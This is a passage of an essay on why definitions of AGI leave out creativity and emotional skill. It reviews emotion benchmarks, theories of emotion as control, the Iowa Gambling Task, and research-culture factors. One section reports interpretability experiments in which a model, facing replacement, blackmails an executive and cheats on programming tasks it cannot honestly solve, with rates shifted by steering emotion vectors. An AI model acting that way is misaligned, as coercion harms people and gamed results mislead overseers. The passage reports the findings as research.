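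The answer keys are also debatable. In a GECo Management question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. One option is to listen until he calms down, at the risk of being late. Another is to cancel the meeting and take him for coffee. The correct answer comes from a theory of conflict management, but someone who chose differently wouldn't necessarily be bad with people.

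The models' best result was on GECo Regulation, which is supposed to measure how well people manage their own emotions. For example, the test-taker imagines being irritated with a boss and picks the healthiest thoughts. A model can do this without feeling irritated, so the 86% score reflects knowledge about regulating emotions. Even people who have this knowledge don't always apply it well.

In a second experiment, ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people each took the original and new versions of one test. The new versions were about as difficult as the originals on average, partly because some were easier and others harder. People scored 93% on the new STEM and 69% on the original, while the new GEMOK-Blends and GECo Management were harder than the originals. Writing a plausible question about grief or embarrassment takes more knowledge than choosing an answer, so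 this is further evidence that the model had good general knowledge of emotions.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models' scores on EQ-Bench, an earlier test of emotional skill, correlate strongly with their scores on general reasoning tests. If this were true of every test of emotional skill, a definition of AGI could leave out that skill and lose very little.

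### Emotional skill in conversation

Tests of conversation give a different picture. Lv and colleagues wrote 480 items in both English and Chinese and tried them on nine models. Some items have correct answers and cover recognising emotions, predicting them, judging what is socially appropriate and spotting a psychological crisis. For the rest, the model has to talk with an emotional user. Lv and colleagues compared the models' conversations in pairs and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a higher rating means more wins. These are the English results:

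| Model | Items with correct answers | Conversation rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 1079 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 50% | 1080 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 1089 |
| Kimi K2 | 47% | 1263 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 1164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44% | 1150 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 891 |

GPT-5 came second on the items with correct answers and second to last in conversation. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.09 in English and about −0.25 in Chinese. With only nine models, the true English correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.7 and 0.6. Still, the results show no sign of the strong positive relationship one would expect if emotional conversation were just reasoning about emotions.

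In one of the Chinese conversations, a woman describes preparing a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao put into words the hurt she had only implied. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options. Lv and colleagues regard this as a weakness, but some people in her position would want practical advice. In English, GPT-5 had the second-highest rating for helping users regulate their emotions and the lowest for sounding natural.

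The models were also bad at detecting emotions that people hide, and none scored above 39% on this in English. In one example from Lv and colleagues, a junior employee responds to vague criticism by asking whether his senior has any specific suggestions. Most models classified him as hurt, but the correct answer was annoyed.

Since people want different things from a conversation, Lubrano and colleagues asked users to judge their own. Eleven American adults had 200 conversations with language models on topics such as money, friends and politics. After each conversation, they reviewed it turn by turn and recorded what they had felt, what the model had done and what they would have preferred. They also ranked three replies at each turn: the model's original, a revised version and one they had written themselves. The researchers then tested how well eleven models, including some newer than those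 in the other study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, could predict these judgements from the conversations.

Opus 4.7 was the best model at predicting which of two replies a person preferred, but it was right only 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It was the worst at answering yes-or-no questions about how the person wanted the model to behave, scoring 77% to Mistral Large's 83%. Lubrano and colleagues conclude that the skills are largely independent. This is tentative because the study had so few participants, and a model might also gain marks by spotting which reply a human had written. But both studies support the main point that a model can be good at one part of emotional skill and poor at another.

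This is a good reason to test emotional skill separately, however it is classified. A tester who thinks of it as reasoning will naturally use a written test, and might then recommend GPT-5 as a companion for lonely people over models that users would find much easier to talk to. Neither study compares the models with people doing the same job, though, so we can't tell from them whether any model consoles people as well as a typical friend does.

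### Simon's argument for interrupts

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer programs left out much of human thought. People's thinking, he wrote, begins in close association with emotions, and almost everything they do serves several motives at once. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, agreed that this was a serious gap and tried to fill it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

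1. The mind can attend to only a few things at a time.
2. It has many goals, such as eating, sleeping, finishing work and pleasing other people.
3. It can put these goals in a queue and deal with them in order. It then needs rules for when to stop working on one. It might stop when it has succeeded, when the result is good enough, when too much time has passed or when every method has failed. Simon called the last two rules "impatience" and "discouragement".
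4. A queue works only if each goal can wait its turn, and in the real world some can't.
5. The mind therefore needs a process that keeps watching for urgent events while other work goes on, and that can stop the other work when one occurs.
6. In people, sudden and intense events do interrupt thought, and they also arouse the body and produce feelings. Simon concluded that the interrupt mechanism is closely connected with what we call emotion.

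Simon illustrated a simple goal with a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street: walk the length of a block, cross the intersection, and repeat until you arrive. Suppose a woman is following this program, with lunch next in her queue, and a car comes round the corner too fast as she crosses an intersection. If she had only the queue, avoiding the car would have to wait until after lunch. But part of her mind has been watching for sudden movement. It stops the walking program and starts another, so she jumps back onto the pavement with her heart pounding. She can then carry on to the 1400 block.

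The new activity may be much more elaborate than a jump, as in Simon's example of a trained soldier who hears aircraft approaching. People also learn to need fewer interruptions. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while an experienced cyclist can talk and balance at the same time, and is calmer as a result. Simon thought interruptions also explained why dealing with other people is so emotional, because they are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings.

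The first five steps are convincing, and they apply to any system with limited attention, several goals and real deadlines. A faster machine might attend to more things at once, but a robot with one body still couldn't cross the road and jump back from it at the same time. The sixth step, however, is about people. Simon said explicitly that he was discussing human behaviour, not what computers could do, and he largely set feelings aside. He also mentioned that EPAM, a program that simulated people memorising nonsense syllables, already had a simple interrupt that let it stop studying one syllable when the next appeared. That interrupt gives no reason to think EPAM felt alarm.

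Simon's argument shows a need for a control process that performs some of the functions of emotion but doesn't have to be emotional in any other way. Burnell and colleagues could say that their framework already allows for such a process. They measure what a system accomplishes and deliberately ignore how it does so, so a machine that can't be interrupted will fail any task that requires interruption.

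That reply depends on having such tasks. A test that gives a system one question at a time can't measure whether the system can drop one task for another. A better test would have the system write a long report and, halfway through, send it a message that a hospital patient's oxygen level is falling. The test would also need to limit the time for responding, because noticing the message an hour later is useless. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed, citing a self-driving car that has to identify hazards quickly, but they don't include speed among their ten faculties.

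### Sloman, Minsky and Picard

Simon's theory explains fright better than slower emotions. He admitted it probably didn't explain the intense feelings people have when listening to music, and it doesn't obviously explain grief either. The philosopher Aaron Sloman developed a version that explains grief better. In a 1981 paper, *Why Robots Will Have Emotions*, he and Monica Croucher argued that an intelligent robot with many motives, limited resources and a changing environment would need mechanisms for generating, comparing and interrupting motives. Those mechanisms could produce emotions as a side effect.

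Sloman later worked with Ian Wright and Luc Beaudoin on an account of grief. In their theory, each new motive has some degree of "insistence", and a filter keeps the less insistent ones from distracting the person. If a man's daughter has died, thoughts of her keep getting through the filter while he is trying to work. He can see that they don't help, but he can't easily keep them out. Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin call this partial loss of control "perturbance". In *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, a comment on their paper, luccogzest credits them with showing what sort of information-processing system a mind must be to grieve at all.

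Sloman's account gives less reason than Simon's to include emotion in a definition. Simon treats emotion as the useful mechanism, whereas Sloman thinks grief can result when useful mechanisms run out of control, much as toast can set off a sensitive smoke alarm. Someone designing an AGI would therefore want the filter but wouldn't require the system to be capable of grief.

Marvin Minsky regarded emotions as ways of thinking, not as something separate from thought. In *The Emotion Machine* he described the mind as a large collection of resources, some of which each emotion turns on and others off. An angry person, for example, acts faster and more forcefully but plans less carefully and has less sympathy for others. Minsky thought the mind switches between these states when it recognises a certain type of problem, so becoming angry resembles switching methods while solving a mathematics problem.

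If Minsky was right, a list of abilities that includes planning and reasoning but not emotion includes most of the mind's resources but leaves out the system for choosing among them. Burnell and colleagues partly include that system as cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. However, Minsky's theory is so broad that it is difficult to test. Under his theory, almost any program that changes its method for a new type of problem would have something like an emotion.

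Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT, made a more practical case in her 1997 book *Affective Computing*. She argued that computers would need to recognise and express emotions to deal naturally with people, and that genuinely intelligent ones might need to have emotions too. Engineers took up the first claim, which is about emotional skill, and built special-purpose systems to detect emotion in faces, voices and text. *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model* contrasts these systems with language models, in which emotional competence may emerge without anyone designing it separately.

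Language models have weakened the case for specially designed emotional mechanisms, at least for written tasks. They don't settle Picard's claim that intelligence may require having emotions. She based this partly on evidence from brain-damaged patients who had impaired emotions and made terrible decisions.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. They did well on ordinary intelligence tests but made disastrous choices about money, work and friends. Damasio proposed that they lacked "somatic markers", emotional signals that people learn to associate with the likely results of a choice. These signals make a choice feel alarming or appealing. For example, most people feel uneasy about lending money to a cousin who has never repaid any. In Damasio's view, the patients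 might know the cousin's record without feeling the unease.

To study this in the laboratory, his colleagues devised a card game. The player gets $2,000 in play money and chooses 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Each card wins something, but some also carry a penalty, and the player can't predict which.

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Win on every card | $100 | $50 |
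| Total penalties per ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result per ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Someone who took all 100 cards from the bad decks would lose $2,500, more than the starting money. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew. They also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. Before healthy players could say what was wrong with the bad decks, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat when about to choose from them. On average they reported a hunch at about the 50th card and could explain the game at about the 80th. The patients didn't sweat in anticipation and played badly. Some worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them.

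Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than the original questions had revealed. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* explains that they replaced the open-ended questions with specific ones about how good each deck was and its average wins, losses and net result. The answers showed that most players knew a good deal about the decks much earlier, and they reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Healthy players might therefore choose well because they know which decks are better, and sweat because they know a choice is risky.

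Maia and McClelland suggested another explanation for the patients' results. The bad decks look attractive at first, because their wins are larger and the heavy penalties come later, so a player has to abandon an early preference. Patients with this kind of brain damage sometimes find that difficult even in much simpler tasks. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. The patients then played about as well as healthy people.

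Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that their theory had never required the players to be ignorant. Its central claim is that emotional signals help people act on what they know, consciously or not. They added that many of the patients do very well on a standard card-sorting test that also requires changing strategy. That is a reasonable defence. Their argument that abandoning an old preference needs a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker, is less convincing. If every signal to stop counts as emotional, it is hard to see what result could count against the theory.

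The role of the body is doubtful too. Damasio described a squirrel that sees a cat, is jolted by its bodily reaction, and runs. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* objects that the squirrel's brain must already have recognised the cat as a threat to produce that reaction, so it could start the running directly. According to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, defenders of the hypothesis answer that none of the criticisms is fatal and that other kinds of evidence, including brain imaging and drug studies, support it.

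Even if Damasio is right about people, the game doesn't show that a machine needs emotion. A very short program could try all the decks for a while, keep a running average of the winnings from each, and then choose the best. It would do well without any emotion. If the programmer deleted the instruction to choose the best deck, the program would still have the right averages but would play badly, rather like the patients who knew which decks to avoid. Both would lack something that turns knowledge into action, which may well be emotion in people but is one line of code in the program.

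Emotion can also make decisions worse. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that the patients do better than healthy people on some tasks. A machine builder would presumably want whatever makes healthy players avoid the bad decks, but not the panic that makes some investors sell everything after a bad week.

### Emotion representations in a language model

Sofroniew and colleagues looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for anything that works like emotion. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. As the model processes a story, its internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged these lists over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

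$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar{h}_k$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activity for emotion $e$, and $v_e$ is the "emotion vector", the pattern that distinguishes $e$ from the other emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says that he feels great after taking some Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants more. When Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose, from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active. This is evidence of emotional skill, because the model has to detect that the situation is frightening even though the user doesn't.

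To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues added or subtracted them while the model was working. In one scenario, the model plays an assistant at a company and reads in the company's emails that a new system will soon replace it. It also learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. Adding or subtracting a small amount of one vector, about 5% of the usual size of the model's internal activity, made a very large difference:

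| Change to the model | How often it blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

The experiment used an early version of the model, because the finished version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect didn't depend simply on whether the mood was good or bad. A moderate amount of "angry" made blackmail more common, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

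The same vectors affected how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks that had no honest solution. Cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as Sofroniew and colleagues went from subtracting the "desperate" vector to adding it. One task required a program that could add up long lists of numbers impossibly fast. With "desperate" added, the model wrote a program that checked only ten numbers, assumed the rest followed the same pattern and used a shortcut formula. Its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so reading that alone would not have revealed the cause.

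The "desperate" vector also became active without interference, rising as the model's honest attempts failed and falling once the cheat worked. This looks more like Simon's "discouragement", which ends one method so that another can start, than like his interrupt. It is good evidence that something in the model helps control it in some of the ways emotion helps control people. But the vector may represent something broader than an emotion, since it also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely.

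Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that they don't imply any feeling. The patterns also differ clearly from human emotion. A man who has just had terrible news stays sad while he reads a joke, whereas the vectors mostly reflect what matters for the next few words. The researchers found no lasting emotional state, though they may have missed one. The model also uses the same vectors for the user and for characters in stories, so an active "afraid" vector may not concern the assistant.

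The experiments also don't show that a model needs these patterns to be capable. The changes affected whether it would blackmail or cheat, which are tendencies rather than abilities. Burnell and colleagues call such tendencies "propensities" and recommend testing them separately from the ten faculties. That is a fair reason to leave emotional control out of a definition of ability, but a company choosing between two systems with identical scores would still want to know which one cheats when its work goes badly.

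## What in the way the field works favours analytical ability?

The reasons people give for leaving creativity and emotional skill out of definitions of AGI are weaker than the reasons for leaving out feelings, so factors other than argument may have helped to exclude these two abilities. Researchers like problems on which they can show progress, and companies like abilities they can sell. AI also took the word "intelligence" from psychology, where it already had a troubled history. Each of these factors could have favoured analytical ability, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

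### How chess came to stand for intelligence

In 1965, when the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify spending expensive computer time on correspondence chess, he called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study drosophila, the fruit fly, because it is easy to keep in a laboratory and they can learn about heredity in general from it. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that the choice of chess had a large and mostly unintended effect on AI research.

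Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth proposers, pointed out in 1950 that the moves and the goal of chess are exactly defined, and the game is neither trivial nor impossibly hard. But draughts and Go have exact rules too, and Ensmenger thinks researchers chose chess over them because of the culture around it. Players already recorded their games in a standard notation, which gave programmers a huge supply of positions to test programs on. Chess also had tournaments and numerical ratings, so anyone could see whether this year's program was better than last year's. Many early computer scientists played chess themselves, and a 1965 article on recruiting computer staff advised employers to look for chess players.

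People also believed that chess took imagination as well as calculation, so it seemed a good test of intelligence in general. The programs that won needed very little imagination. They used a method called minimax, in which the program looks several moves ahead and scores each position it reaches, partly by counting pieces (1 point for a pawn, 9 for a queen). Positive scores favour White. Suppose move A would let Black choose between positions worth +3 and −2, while move B would let Black choose between +1 and 0. Black will pick the lower score, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0, and White should play B. The program repeats this at every level of the search. There are far too many possible continuations to search to the end of the game, but a faster computer can look further ahead and will play better even if nobody has learned anything new about chess.

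Shannon had preferred programs that, like strong human players, examine only the promising moves. But minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and it got better with every new computer. After a minimax program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned the selective approach. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining 200 million positions a second. The computer scientist John McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

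Ensmenger has good evidence that tournaments narrowed research on chess programs, since people dropped the alternatives once minimax started winning. His larger claim, that chess distracted the field from more productive work, is harder to establish. Other researchers were working on language and chemistry during the same years, and we can't compare AI with a version of the field that never took up chess. The selective programs that people dropped were also analytical, so researchers wouldn't necessarily have studied creativity or emotion otherwise.

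The Computer History Museum traces the importance of chess and Go back to a Western philosophical tradition that ranks logic above emotional and social abilities. That tradition may well be part of why chess had such prestige. But to show that it determined the choice of chess, a historian would need evidence about why particular researchers picked the game, and Ensmenger's practical reasons explain their decisions fairly well without the tradition.

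### Benchmarks and agreed answers

Benchmark scores now play much the same role as chess ratings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers chase the top score on popular benchmarks because it brings them reputation and money, even though the scores are often a poor guide to how a system performs in real use. A doctoral student who raises a model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 71% to 78% can report the result in one line of a table. A student who gets a model to write better short stories has to recruit and pay readers, then persuade reviewers to trust the readers' judgement. The stories will be harder to publish, even if they are the more important result.

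The field prefers questions with agreed answers, which is not quite the same as preferring analysis. Deciding whether a war was just takes a great deal of analysis but has no agreed answer. Written tests of emotional intelligence do have answer keys, and language models have done very well on them. Emotional skills that can't be marked against a key, such as comforting someone in conversation, are harder to test. I think this pattern fits a preference for easy marking better than a dislike of emotion.

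Once a measure is in use, it can be hard to replace. *Unsocial Intelligence* draws on social scientists' research into common standards, such as university rankings, which people increasingly take for granted as they organise their work around them. A laboratory that has spent years comparing its models on the same mathematics problems will be reluctant to switch to a test that makes the old results useless.

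Ease of measurement affected at least one framework for AGI. Burnell and colleagues gave the difficulty of judging creative quality as a reason for not testing creativity as a separate ability. Their explanation is better evidence of cause than anything we could infer from the habits of the field. But the difficulty didn't force their decision, because Morris and colleagues recognised the same problem and still wanted to include creative tasks.

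### Training on answers a program can check

In 2025 and 2026, checkable answers became more important for training as well as for testing. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a high reward. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained an experimental version of its R1 model mainly by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics, programming and similar problems. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. Other leading developers used similar methods.

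Suppose the problem is to find how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. Since $360 = 2^3 \times 3^2 \times 5$, a divisor can contain anywhere from no 2s to three, from no 3s to two, and either no 5 or one, which gives $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ divisors. The model makes eight attempts and gets 24 in three of them. A program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each of the others 0, so the average reward is 0.375. In simplified form, one common method then calculates

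$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average. The correct attempts get +0.625 and the wrong ones −0.375. Training makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely and the reasoning in the others less likely.

Suppose the task is to write a short story about a woman returning to her childhood home. The model writes eight stories, but there is no correct story to compare them with. The developer could ask readers to choose their favourites, or train a second model to predict their choices and use its predictions as rewards. If that second model slightly overrates stories that end with rain on a window, training will make such endings more and more common.

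| | Divisors of 360 | Story about the house |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | A program that compares the answer with 24 | Readers, or a model that predicts their choices |
| Same reward if marked again by someone else | Yes | Often not |
| Human work to mark a million attempts | Almost none | About 50,000 hours, at three minutes a story |
| What the model may learn by mistake | To reach 24 by bad reasoning | To suit the quirks of whoever or whatever does the marking |

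Companies can train models without an answer key. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, wrote in 2025 that it had its Kimi K2 model judge its own answers to open-ended requests against written criteria. Kimi K2 had the highest conversation rating of the nine models that Lv and colleagues tested. We can't tell from one model whether the method was responsible, but the rating is an encouraging sign.

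DeepSeek's comparison of the same model before and after training is good evidence that rewarding correct answers causes large gains in mathematics. The evidence that it harms creative work is much weaker. Patel and colleagues found that models' answers to open-ended prompts became more alike between 2023 and 2026, but developers changed many other things in those years. Definitions of AGI were already leaving out creativity in 1997, so this kind of training can't explain why they began to do so. It may reinforce the habit, because people who see mathematics scores rise every few months will be tempted to treat them as a measure of progress towards AGI, but so far this is only a plausible explanation.

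### Commercial demand and funding

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) write in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that industry and venture capital favour definitions based on measurable usefulness because they want a clear return on their investment. This sounds right, but the paper includes no data on what investors have asked for or refused to fund.

There is more direct evidence that money has shaped at least one definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had signed an agreement under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's public definition, based on economically valuable work, doesn't mention profit. If the reports are correct, the agreement's definition came directly from commercial interests.

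A profit target doesn't particularly favour analytical ability. A business could reach $100 billion by designing drugs, producing films or keeping lonely people company, and customers already pay for image generators and companion chatbots. Programming seems an especially attractive skill for AI companies to train because businesses will pay for it and a computer can check much of the work. A model that consoles people well may also attract customers, but improving that skill is slower and more expensive.

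Companies' preferences matter more because computing is expensive. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that even top research universities have only a fraction of the computing power of large corporations, which gives industry an advantage in setting the goals of research. A university group that believes artistic creativity belongs in the definition of AGI might be unable to train a large model to test the idea.

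The evidence on public funding is thin. *Unsocial Intelligence* cites an interview with a researcher who knew of no grants on offer in 2023 for studying consciousness in AI, but this is one person's knowledge of one year, and it concerns felt emotion, not emotional skill. Ensmenger describes how the Lighthill Report, a very critical British report on AI, led to funding cuts in the 1970s. Chess programs were useful to the field then because they kept getting visibly better. This helps explain why researchers promoted chess, but it doesn't show that anyone had refused to pay for work on emotion.

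### Weizenbaum on judgment and calculation

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum became one of AI's best-known critics after writing ELIZA, a mid-1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for certain words in what a user typed and turned the sentence into a question. If someone complained about "everybody", it could ask who in particular they were thinking of. Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with such a simple program.

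Weizenbaum (1972) argued in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* that people were letting technology determine which questions they asked. Where a simple man would ask whether something is good, he wrote, people guided by technology ask whether it will work, and eventually even wisdom is reduced to what computers can handle. He explained that "whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers". On this view, researchers who begin by asking what they can score will end up defining intelligence as only what they can score.

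In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished judgment from calculation. *The Limits of Computation*, an article about ELIZA, quotes his view that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and may get some right, but "ought not be given such tasks". He objected to the basis on which a computer decides. Suppose a judge must decide whether to send a mother of small children to prison. A program might recommend the same sentence as a good judge, but without knowing what it is like to lose a parent or to be afraid for a child. Weizenbaum thought no human should accept a decision made on that basis.

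In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) saw no limit in principle to the intelligence a computer could reach. But he thought it would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer can't grow up among people as a child does. He also complained that McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that cutting nerve connections in the brain also "cures" some mental disorders, but does terrible harm.

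Weizenbaum's main concern was which tasks people should hand over to machines, so one could accept his warnings and still define AGI purely by analytical ability. He also suggested how convenience could narrow the idea of intelligence, and the history of chess fits his suggestion rather well. But he illustrated the process without showing how often it happens.

### Adam on whose knowledge AI modelled

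In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), Alison Adam approached the question through feminist philosophy. Philosophers often analyse knowledge with the formula "S knows that p", where p is some fact and S could be anyone. Adam asked who S was in AI systems. In the chapter *The Knowing Subject in AI*, she examined two of them. Cyc was an attempt to give a computer common sense by having people enter an enormous number of facts by hand, and Soar was Allen Newell's design for a complete cognitive system. She argued that researchers had developed AI's reasoning methods on highly constrained and artificial problems.

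According to the online summary *Adam's view on AI and its specific problems*, Adam contrasted "knowing that" with "knowing how", which a person can acquire only through practice, and held that AI had left out women's knowledge. *Expert Systems*, on the same website, gives her example of a parent who must cook and collect the children from school as efficiently as possible. Soar could solve a chess problem but would fail on this one.

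Planning the evening is partly an analytical problem, so Adam's example doesn't show that Soar was too rational. The hard part is what the parent knows without thinking, such as that onions burn if you leave them on the stove and that a five-year-old can't wait alone at the school gate. Someone who tests a program mostly on puzzles may never notice that it lacks this knowledge.

Adam's examples support her claim that these systems represented a narrow range of knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that gender was the reason. Stronger evidence would come from comparing the systems with similar projects designed by women, or from records of the designers rejecting domestic problems as unimportant. Her criticism applies less well to the knowledge in language models, because they learn from text written by millions of people, including recipes and advice for parents. It still applies to skills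 that people rarely write down.

### Cave on ranking people by intelligence

Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, examines how people have used the idea of intelligence. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet created a test to find children who needed special education. American psychologists, several of them active in the eugenics movement, adapted it to rank everybody. During the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham, who later created the SAT, used the results to argue that some races were more intelligent than others. He eventually admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

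Stephen Cave suggests that this history still affects AI. In a 2014 article, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave replies that this is true only if "intelligence" covers every human talent. He quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who says that intelligence tests "do not measure creativity or wisdom", among many other things we value. People who switch between the broad meaning of intelligence and the narrow one that tests measure can credit a high-scoring machine with abilities that nobody tested.

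Cave also cites a survey which found that academic fields that put more emphasis on brilliance, such as computer science, had fewer women and African Americans. The survey concerns who works in a field, so it doesn't show that a different workforce would have defined AGI differently. Cave presents most of the links he draws to AI as hypotheses. He takes no position on the science of general intelligence and doesn't ask people to stop using the word.

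At least one definition of AGI has a documented link to mental testing, because Hendrycks and colleagues took its list of abilities from CHC theory. The definition inherited some of its coverage this way, but that doesn't show that it inherited the prejudices of people like Brigham. Hendrycks and colleagues also didn't adopt the list unchanged, since they added theory of mind.

### Hidden choices of value

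*Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin and others, calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. A teacher who calls a pupil intelligent is saying what the pupil can do and also that it is worth being able to do. A definition of AGI therefore involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having or building, even if it is presented as a technical standard.

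Morris and colleagues proposed the "Levels of AGI" as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. The same list of abilities may not be best for all three purposes. For instance, a government worried about risk would want to know how well a model can deceive people, but few people would count better deception as progress. Someone has to decide which purpose matters most, and that decision depends on values.

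AI researchers do not always put logic first. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, which suggests that they considered translation and fluent writing more important than accurate calculation. This may be because people tend to value whatever the latest systems do well, which was chess in the 1970s, language in 2023 and mathematics by 2026.

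This argument about thick concepts doesn't depend on evidence about causes. If intelligence is partly an evaluative idea, every definition of it contains a choice of values, including a definition that gives creativity and emotion equal weight. Because the argument applies to every definition, it can't explain why so many people made one choice and not another.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of measurable targets can answer that a clear target lets researchers find out when they are wrong. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, published a proposal to use chess ratings as a general measure of how far AI still had to go. The measure turned out to be a bad one, since Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do nothing else, but researchers learned this because the target was precise enough to tell when a program had met it. Go later helped correct the reliance on search. It has so many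 possible moves that minimax search did badly, and AlphaGo, the program that eventually beat the best players, relied heavily on neural networks.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to abandon measurement, but it is a poor reason to leave things out, because researchers can't correct a weakness they never measure. Even a rough test of how well a model comforts people would reveal a complete failure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would work. But they think words like "intelligence" and "general" will encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them, so they would prefer many specific goals.

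Another reply is that a narrow definition needn't deny the value of anything else. In physics, "work" means force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force. On this definition, a waiter who stands still holding a heavy tray does no work on it, but that doesn't mean the waiter's job has no value. Someone can likewise use "AGI" for a machine with human-level analytical ability and still think that kindness matters more. However, most people don't hear "artificial general intelligence" as a technical term, and companies that use it to attract investors have little reason to correct them.

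AI researchers have studied both creativity and emotion. Picard's *Affective Computing* came out in 1997, the same year that Gubrud used the term AGI. Since 2010, researchers in computational creativity have held their own international conference every year, and affective computing has had its own journal. This is strong evidence against the idea that the field as a whole considered these subjects worthless. It may also help to explain their absence from definitions of AGI, since someone writing a definition can easily leave them to other specialists.

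## Does the choice of definition change the verdict on a system?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within a week, some people were calling it AGI and others were denying that it was, though they had seen much the same test results. A few disagreed about what Astra could do, but most were using different definitions, and Astra meets only some of them.

### The claims of September 2026

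OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he guessed that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted online that "AGI has arrived".

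According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or how much evidence he would need. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used one of OpenAI's phrases, "generally smarter than humans", but the phrase is vague. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans it meant and what the system had to be smarter at.

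In March, Huang described AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but his September post didn't mention this definition, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The company would not have to last, since R&D World reports that he had in mind a briefly popular app. It also reports that he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Nobody has shown that Astra can build such an app.

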